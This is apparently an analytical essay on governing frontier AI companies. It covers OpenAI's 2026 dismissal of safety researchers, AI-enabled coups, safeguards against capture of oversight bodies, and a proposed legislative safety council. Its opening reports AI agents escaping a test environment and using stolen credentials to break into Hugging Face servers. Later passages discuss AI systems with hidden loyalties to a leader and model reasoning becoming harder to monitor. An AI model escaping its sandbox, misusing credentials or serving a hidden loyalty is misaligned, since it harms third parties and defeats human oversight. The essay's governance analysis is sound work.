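In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September Altman promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Within about three weeks, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety.

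Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two internal advisory groups on 8 October. The following accounts come from their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and their posts about it.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | The researcher's account of the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI told him orally that it was about how he had communicated with METR |
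| Mikita Balesni | The same investigation, and work with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring | He believes he put safety above the company's short-term interests; he had told his managers what he was doing and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Jasmine Wang | Co-leader of the programme that sets out evidence for a model's safety | OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email; she had it for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive message within minutes |

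OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reported that the company alleged a pattern of violations but did not disclose them, and did not link the firings to METR or Hugging Face.

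A company with secrets that criminals or foreign governments would like to steal must be able to dismiss employees who mishandle them, and it may have good reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal. The main dispute is whether the policies were clear. The researchers say OpenAI was still writing its rules for outside investigators while Korbak was working with METR. The written rules, the messages he sent and OpenAI's treatment of other employees who did similar things would settle much of the dispute. The committee is in a far better position than the public to ask for them.

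The safety committee's known powers cover releases and safety procedures, not personnel. But it could reasonably take up several of the letter's requests, including clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations and a guarantee that the firings won't become an excuse to limit METR's access.

The dismissals could weaken oversight even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Balesni says he discussed his work with board members, and an employee told McCauley about the breach in India. If the researchers are right that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, directors will hear less of what managers don't tell them. OpenAI could dismiss three specialists without endangering the business, but the directors of 2023 could not have replaced 745 people. Staff pressure is therefore strongest on matters most employees care about, such as pay or a popular leader, and weaker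 on technical risks that only a few of them understand.

### If AI can replace the staff

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. People who seize power have always needed others to carry out their orders, and soldiers or officials who refuse can stop them. A leader whose AI systems could do the same work would need far fewer people to cooperate. The paper identifies three dangers: AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, loyalties hidden inside systems that other people use, and exclusive access by a few people to the most powerful AI capabilities. The paper is mainly about seizing a state, but the reasoning also applies to a company whose leader wants to ignore its overseers.

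A simple calculation shows how the staff's power would shrink. Suppose a plan is worth *B* to the leader and a share *q* of the staff would resign over it. The company is worth *V* with everyone at work, and AI can do a fraction *a* of the missing people's jobs. If value falls in proportion to the work left undone, the leader goes ahead when

*B* > *q* × (1 − *a*) × *V*.

Let *V* be 100, *B* be 10 and *q* be 0.4. Without AI, the leader would lose 40 from the resignations, more than the plan's benefit of 10, and so drops the plan. When AI can do 80% of the work, the loss falls to 8 and the leader goes ahead. The decision changes once AI can do 75% of the work (*a* = 0.75), well before it can replace everyone.

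The proportional rule may be wrong. If a few engineers do work that AI can't do and everything else depends on, each of them gains power as their colleagues leave. But a leader would then need to win over only those few, just as a small committee is easier to capture than a large one. The leader would still need chip suppliers, customers and a government willing to let the company operate.

Staff can also work against oversight. In 2023 OpenAI's employees defeated its board, which might have held firm if it could have used AI to keep the company running without them. Automation takes power from employees whichever side they support, and gives it to whoever controls the AI systems. The board may formally have that control, but managers normally hold the passwords and assign the computing power. A further objection is that leaders could use the fear of a coup as a pretext for appointing their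 own allies to supervise AI companies.

AI systems might refuse harmful orders, as employees can, but a company's leader may influence how the company trains them. Davidson and colleagues therefore worry that the systems could be loyal to the leader. Overseers would have to check the training themselves or have someone independent do it.

OpenAI aims to have AI systems do a significant fraction of its research by 2028, according to SmarterX, an AI education company. But Reuters reported in March 2026 that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce to 8,000 by the end of the year, which suggests that it still needed people. Nothing published indicates that AI took over the dismissed researchers' work.

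The Hugging Face break-in suggests that a leader who replaced employees with AI agents might not be able to control them either. This would not help an oversight body, which would have neither loyal staff nor reliable agents to work through. Korbak and colleagues warn that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor, and quote Pachocki's view that the ability to follow models' written reasoning is "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". If that continues, an auditor looking for a hidden loyalty will have less evidence to examine while companies hand more of their work to AI.

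## Safeguards against capture and their cost in accountability

Most safeguards protect an oversight body against one kind of pressure and leave it more exposed to another. If Chen had served a single long term, the chief executive could not have threatened to block her reappointment. But she would still have needed a job afterwards, and his company might have offered her one. Safeguards can also protect members who are careless, mistaken or already captured, because a rule that stops a captor from removing them also prevents everyone else from doing so.

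| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What it makes easier |
|---|---|---|
| Long staggered terms | Replacing a majority quickly | Keeping a bad majority in office |
| Appointment by several outside parties | Filling the body with one party's allies | Deadlock and empty seats |
| More members | Winning over a majority one at a time | Leaving the work to someone else |
| Secret ballots | Paying or punishing members for their votes | Hiding a corrupt or careless vote |
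| Published agreements and votes | Overruling the body in secret | Finding out which members to press |
| Independent funding | Threatening the budget | Ignoring justified complaints |
| Selection by lot | Choosing loyal members | Misleading inexperienced ones |
| A right for outsiders to sue | Ignoring the body's mandate | Delaying decisions in court |

### Terms, appointments and size

Suppose the nine members of a council serve nine-year terms, and one term ends each year. Someone who names every successor needs five years to fill a majority of the seats, which is longer than a US president's term. Company boards provide some evidence that such delays work. *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002) studied hostile bids for American companies in the late 1990s. An effective staggered board raised the average target's chance of staying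 independent from 34% to 61%, but it also reduced the returns of the targets' shareholders by an estimated 8–10%.

Sharing out the appointments stops any one party from filling a body with its allies. The Italian president, parliament and senior judges each choose five of the 15 members of Italy's Constitutional Court, who serve nine years and cannot serve again. But any of the three can leave its seats empty. In December 2015 parliament filled three vacancies only after more than 30 rounds of voting. The US Federal Election Commission has six seats, of which one party may hold at most three, and most decisions need four votes. It had too few members to act for most of the time between September 2019 and December 2020. No outside party appoints any of the overseers at OpenAI or Anthropic, because the OpenAI Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors.

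The people who supply a board with evidence need protection too. Caputo pointed out in 2024 that OpenAI's chief executive appointed the Safety Advisory Group, that its membership rotated every year and that its rules did not protect members from removal. He proposed that the board approve appointments, that members be protected from dismissal and that a separate fund pay for their work. He acknowledges that this would slow the company down. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose a law requiring every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. Such a law would guarantee that a committee existed, but it would close few of the routes to capture if the company chose the members and supplied all their evidence.

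Adding members helps when someone tries to influence them separately, but much less when a threat is aimed at the whole body, as the earlier arithmetic showed. A larger body also gives each member less reason to work. On a council of fifty, one vote so rarely decides the outcome that a member may not bother to read a 300-page test report.

### Secret and published votes

After the scandal over its 2010 vote, FIFA let all its national associations, not just its executive committee, choose the hosts of the men's World Cup. It also made the ballot public, and in 2018 it published how each association voted when North America's bid for the 2026 tournament beat Morocco's by 134 to 65. Bribing a majority of some 200 associations would be much harder than bribing a majority of 24 people. But a larger electorate has little power if someone else settles the choice before the vote. In December 2024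 the associations approved the hosts for 2030 and 2034 by acclamation, with only one bid for each tournament.

Publishing a body's debates has different effects from publishing its votes. In 1993 the US Federal Reserve agreed to release transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members became less willing to voice disagreement after the change. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, also found more conformity, but they found that members prepared more thoroughly, and they judged the net effect to be positive. For an AI council, this evidence favours publishing votes and written reasons promptly and delaying release of the discussions. The company would learn how each member voted, but it would probably find out anyway.

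Publishing the agreements that define a body's powers has fewer drawbacks. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, found that Anthropic's charter, as it stood before the listing, could require certain decisions to be approved by either 61% of the directors or one particular investor-backed director. The trust's four directors made up 57% of the seven-member board, so they could not reach that threshold alone. An unpublished agreement with investors specified the decisions, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust's majority could do anything important by itself. It is hard to see how hiding which decisions need this approval protects the trust, though Anthropic may have good reasons to keep other terms, such as a chip price, secret.

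### Money, lots and lawsuits

A body with its own income can still lose it if a captor chooses its head, because the head can decline the money. Congress let the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its budget from the Federal Reserve so that it would not depend on yearly votes, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's new acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment.

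An endowment would give an AI council more secure funding. If the council spends $50 million a year and can safely draw 4% of its capital annually, it needs $1.25 billion. The endowment should hold no shares in AI companies, or the council would lose money each time it halted a valuable model.

Drawing members by lot prevents a company from choosing people sympathetic to it. From 1268 to 1797, Venice used nine rounds of lots and votes to select the 41 men who elected its doge, so that no family could know in advance whom to bribe. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl suggested that about a thousand randomly chosen citizens could study a difficult issue for a year and advise the public on it. In the Gujarat trial, random assignment was one of four changes that together made auditors more honest.

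A council chosen by lottery tends to reflect the biases of the people eligible to serve. By the earlier calculation, a council of nine has a 2% chance of a captured majority if one-fifth of the eligible people favour the company regardless of the evidence, and a 73% chance if three-fifths do. Restricting eligibility to people with experience of building advanced models could easily produce a pool as biased as the second. But members without that experience would depend more on whoever explained the tests to them.

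People outside an AI company can sue it for injuries. OpenAI, for example, faces several wrongful-death lawsuits over ChatGPT (Fortune, 2026). But such lawsuits don't let outsiders enforce the company's mission. According to Fried and Reiter, if OpenAI's overseers put profit first, the state attorneys general might intervene but may lack the will, resources or political influence to do so effectively, and it is unclear who else could sue.

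Musk's lawsuit shows what a wider right to sue could achieve and how competitors could misuse it. He lost, but the case made public most of what outsiders know about the 2023 crisis. However, he also controls a rival AI developer. A narrower right might let designated groups ask a court to make a council publish its reasons or hold a required vote, without letting the court replace the council's judgement with its own.

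### Splitting oversight between two bodies

A company that wants to silence two inspectors has to pay both of them. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) develops this idea in a model where two regulators each learn part of what a single regulator would know, and neither knows what the other has found. Each can therefore hide less for the company than a single regulator could, and the government can keep both honest at a lower cost.

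A simpler example shows how a saving can arise. Suppose exposure would cost the company $12 million, and giving an inspector a favour worth $1 costs it $1.50. As in Laffont and Tirole's model, a single inspector with proof of a fault needs a reward of $8 million for reporting it. Now let two inspectors have the same proof. The government pays $4 million to an inspector who reports alone, or $2 million each if both report. To keep both silent, the company must give each one the $4 million available for reporting alone, which costs

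2 × 1.5 × $4 million = $12 million.

The company gains nothing by paying them. Both inspectors report, and the government pays $4 million in rewards, half of what it paid before.

However, the government pays for the second inspection at every release, but pays rewards only when there is a fault. If one release in five has a fault, the government saves an average of $0.8 million per release, so by this calculation a second inspection that costs more than that is not worth buying. The calculation leaves out the harm from faults that a single inspector would have hidden or missed, which for an AI model could far exceed those savings. In the earlier example of a bad report that costs a developer $300 million, a second inspection also only reduces the total reward from $200 million to $100 million, which is still too much for any committee.

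Duplication has other drawbacks. Two bodies can give a company contradictory orders, and each may assume that the other has run the hardest test. The inspectors can also agree to stay silent and share the company's money. Duplication works best when the inspectors have different employers, seldom meet and don't depend on the same AI model to grade the results.

### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments license several private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. The government would set the result it wants, such as high confidence that a model does not help terrorists make biological weapons. The regulators would devise the tests, compete for clients, and lose their licences if they failed to deliver that result. Hadfield and Clark argue that private regulators would invest in better ways of testing AI, which governments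 are poorly placed to do.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a similar system that companies could choose to join. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Clark works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who wrote the second proposal, has since joined OpenAI. Their employers would be among the regulators' most important clients.

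Companies may shop for the mildest regulator, and banking shows that this can happen. In March 2007 Countrywide Financial, then the largest American mortgage lender, switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the lenders it supervised. Within a year Countrywide needed a rescue, and Congress later abolished the office. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) offers more systematic evidence from the many American banks that federal and state officials take turns examining on a fixed schedule. The federal examiners lowered these banks' ratings almost twice as often as the state examiners did.

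Under Ball's proposal, if the government revokes a negligent regulator's licence, all of that regulator's clients lose their protection from lawsuits, including those that did nothing wrong. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid a lax regulator. But the threat becomes less believable as the lax regulator gains clients. If four of the six leading developers used it, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and officials might be unwilling to do that.

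Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators could help their clients cheat, and that an industry of two or three developers might not support enough regulators for them to compete with one another. They also warn that the model fails if governments do not pay for proper supervision. They note that credit-rating agencies faced neither liability for their errors nor formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis.

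Fixed rotation of regulators, as in American banking, would prevent developers from shopping for one. It would also remove much of the competition for clients that is meant to make regulators inventive. Rotation looks better for tests of catastrophic risks, since few companies build the most advanced models, while competition may do more good for ordinary AI products, which have thousands of makers.

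### Legal independence and real independence

A body's rules are an unreliable guide to how independently it acts. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) scored the central bank laws of 72 countries on how governors were appointed and dismissed, who controlled policy, what goals the law set and how freely the bank could lend to the government. Greater legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones.

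A much simpler measure explained inflation better in developing countries:

turnover = changes of governor ÷ years.

Argentina's law gave central bank governors four-year terms, which would produce a turnover of 0.25 a year if every governor served in full. Actual turnover was 0.93 a year, so governors lasted about 13 months on average. They customarily resigned when the government changed, even if their terms had not ended.

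The turnover rate of central bank governors can reveal pressure that is not apparent from the law. It is an imperfect measure of independence, because a government may dismiss a governor for failing to control inflation, and an obedient governor can stay for decades.

Anthropic's trust named its first five trustees in September 2023. Four of them have left, and so has Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Fried and Reiter list as a trustee in January 2026. That is five departures from five seats in about three years, or roughly one-third of the seats each year. At least one departure was innocent, since Paul Christiano left for a government job. The group is too small for its turnover rate to be strong evidence of pressure, but the trustees have had little time to learn about the company they oversee. If Anthropic and OpenAI published the reason for every early departure, outsiders would have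 better evidence than the rules alone provide.

### A body that no one can remove

Suppose again that a council has a 2% chance of being captured each year and stays captured because nobody can remove its members. Suppose also that a power to remove them would raise that risk to 6%, because would-be captors could misuse it, but would give the public a 50% chance each year of restoring a captured council.

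| Years since the start | Chance that a permanent council is captured | Chance that a removable council is captured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| 6 | 11.4% | 10.6% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 10.7% |

On these invented numbers, the irremovable council is safer for the first five years and increasingly dangerous after that. A body meant to last for generations needs a power of removal, though one meant to last only through a short emergency can reasonably do without it.

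Fried and Reiter think that insulated overseers can also fail without being captured. Their main example is the special board that Unilever agreed to when it bought the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000. The board was meant to protect the company's social mission and brand. Unilever owned the company, appointed its chief executive and controlled operations, but it could not remove nine of the 11 directors, who chose their own successors. For about two decades, Unilever and the board kept their disputes private.

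In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The directors opposed sales in the territories that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor intervened and a series of lawsuits began. In 2022 Unilever gave Zinger what he needed to sell the ice cream permanently, in the territories as well as in Israel. In 2025 it spun off its ice cream businesses.

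Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the directors hurt the investors and also caused the opposite of what they themselves wanted. They define "Ben & Jerry's risk" as the danger that overseers will do both. They see the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 crisis, after which prominent safety-minded researchers left the company.

Their comparison of the two AI companies dates from May 2026, before Anthropic's listing.

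| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the overseers must pursue | The mission alone | A balance of mission, profit and other people's interests |
| What company directors may consider on safety | The mission alone | The same balance |
| Power over a release | A committee can halt it | The trust can act only through the directors it elects |
| Investors' remedy | Two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to one-third of the directors within 12 months | An undisclosed supermajority can end the trust |

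They conclude that Anthropic is less likely to suffer such a collapse, mainly because of the investors' "kill switch", but accept that the switch makes its overseers more likely to do too little. The lawyers who designed the trust called it "a kind of modest experiment" in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, and it makes sense to be able to end an experiment. But investors lose money whether overseers do their job well or badly, so they are a poor choice to hold the switch alone. If the switch still exists after the listing, the founders' votes may decide whether anyone can use it.

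Two failures are a small sample, and both have other explanations. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) blames the Ben & Jerry's failure on a structure that exposed the company's mission to an unchecked parent company. Unilever could defeat the directors because it controlled the business, which suggests that their lack of power was as much a problem as their lack of restraint. The directors may also have exceeded their mandate, since the company's articles describe its mission as "nonpartisan". Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes he describes. At OpenAI, as the exit game showed, the directors lost largely because Microsoft and the staff could leave together, and a kill switch would only have let investors win sooner.

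### Dahl's case against guardians

A deeper objection applies even to overseers who make no mistakes. Dahl called rule by a minority who claim to know best "guardianship", an idea that goes back to Plato. He argued that guardians would need technical knowledge, an understanding of what is good for people, and the will to act on it, but expertise supplies only the technical knowledge. Suppose a model would speed up the search for new medicines but has a 1% chance of helping someone start an epidemic. A biologist can help estimate the 1%, but science can't settle whether the medicines are worth that risk. Dahl also doubted that guardians would stay virtuous once they had power, or that they would protect the interests of people who could not vote them out.

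Dahl accepted that people could delegate decisions to experts, but he distinguished this from giving up control of those decisions for good. A patient who lets a surgeon operate can still refuse the next operation or find another surgeon. Likewise, citizens can let a council decide which models are safe, as long as they keep the power to change its mandate or take the decision back. Dahl argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that Americans had in effect already surrendered decisions about nuclear war to a small group of guardians.

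By this standard, the public has not delegated anything to OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's trust, because the companies' founders created both. Legislatures can still pass laws that override these bodies, so the public has not lost control for good either. But if a council steered an AI system more capable than any government, and the system enforced the council's decisions, a legislature that voted to dismiss the council's members might be unable to remove them.

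Defenders of guardians reply that voters know little about AI, that elections come too rarely to deal with a fast-moving danger, and that future generations have no vote. These are good reasons to let experts act quickly, but they don't show that the experts need permanent power. The argument is strongest for a council that can only delay a release, because the public can usually reverse a delay but may be unable to undo a catastrophe.

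### Who guards the guardians

If each overseer needs another overseer, the chain seems to have no end. In his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz answered that overseers can watch one another. No body would be at the top, and each would answer to another. For example, a council could check whether inspectors had done their tests, the inspectors could report a council that ignored a failed test, and a court could hear complaints about either.

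A circle of monitors who check one another fails if the members agree to protect one another. Each must therefore gain more from reporting misconduct than from keeping quiet. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, shows how to test this by sometimes arranging misconduct and paying the monitor to find it. For AI, a second laboratory could secretly plant a known fault in one of every ten models the inspectors receive. Inspectors who reported no problems would reveal that they were careless or dishonest, without anyone having to wait for a real disaster.

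### Are courts and central banks a good precedent?

Insulated bodies can be legitimate. Judges and central bankers are not elected in most countries, yet most people accept their decisions. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets conditions for this kind of legitimacy. Among other things, he wants legislatures to delegate only when they can state a goal clear enough to monitor, the public broadly agrees on that goal, and the agency will not make major choices about who gains and who loses.

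An AI council could have a narrow mandate, but the missions of Anthropic and OpenAI are too loosely worded to give their overseers one. A council that could halt only models that failed named tests for biological, cyber or loss-of-control risks would come much closer to Tucker's standard. It would still need some discretion, because new models may have dangers that no existing test covers.

Courts also earn acceptance by publishing their reasons. An AI council could do the same for most decisions, but publishing a full account of how a model helps to make a weapon would be dangerous. In such cases, the council could publish its reasoning and let a judge with security clearance examine the details it withholds. This is a weaker safeguard than full publication, and a government that controls the clearances could still abuse the arrangement.

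Governments can openly take power back from central banks. Under New Zealand's 1989 law, ministers agreed a published inflation target with the governor and could override the bank's objective only through a temporary public order, so voters could see the interference and judge it. The same principle could apply to an AI council, whose power should lapse unless the legislature renews it. Private overseers lack this check. The public can change the laws that apply to Anthropic's trust, for example, but it can't decline to renew the trustees.

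The precedents therefore support a narrow public council much better than a self-electing body with a broad mission. They are imperfect even for the narrow council, since courts have had centuries to build public trust, and the Federal Reserve's tenure protections did not stop Nixon from pressuring Arthur Burns.

### A nine-member council

The following design combines the safeguards for a council that a legislature has created.

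| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Halt models that fail named tests, or that show a comparable new danger, with written reasons |
| Terms | Nine years, not renewable, with one seat changing each year |
| Appointments | The legislature, a panel of senior judges and the national scientific academies choose three members each |
| Empty seats | After 90 days, a draw from a published list of qualified candidates |
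| Votes | Four to halt a release for 60 days, five to extend the halt |
| Evidence | Two separate inspectors with full access; no release until 30 days after the council has all the results |
| Money | An endowment without AI shares |
| Later jobs | No work for an AI developer for three years, with pay during that time |
| Publication | Votes and reasons within 30 days, with dangerous details going to a judge |
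| Removal | Individuals only for misconduct, after a court hearing; the whole council by two votes of the legislature six months apart |
| Expiry | The council closes after ten years unless the legislature renews it |

Suppose again that each member has an independent 0.2 chance of being compromised and that the honest members agree. To prevent even a 60-day halt, a company must compromise six of the nine members, which has about a 0.3% chance. To stop a harmless model, a rival needs four members for a 60-day halt (8.6%) and five for a longer one (2.0%). The lower threshold for a short halt makes it easier to act on a warning but also makes false alarms more likely. This tradeoff seems fair if 60 days is enough to repeat a disputed test.

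Adding a 5% chance of a common shock, one that compromises the whole council at once, raises the company's chance of preventing a halt from 0.3% to 5.3%, so almost all the remaining risk comes from threats to the whole council. The government is the most serious of these threats because the council has no police and depends on officials to enforce a halt. A government that wants a model for its army or its spies would not have to win over any of the nine members. It could refuse to enforce the halt, deny the members security clearances or order the developer to release the model anyway.

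Each developer could deposit a $2 billion bond, which it would lose if it released a model the council had halted. Defying the council would then be expensive even if officials did not enforce the halt, but a government could promise to repay the money. Cloud providers could also agree by contract not to run halted models, though this would give more companies influence over enforcement, and the government could threaten them too.

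The legislature could also require any government override to be a signed, published order that expires after 30 days unless the legislature confirms it. This would make lawful overrides visible and give the council, the courts and the voters a decision to challenge, but it would not stop officials prepared to break the law.
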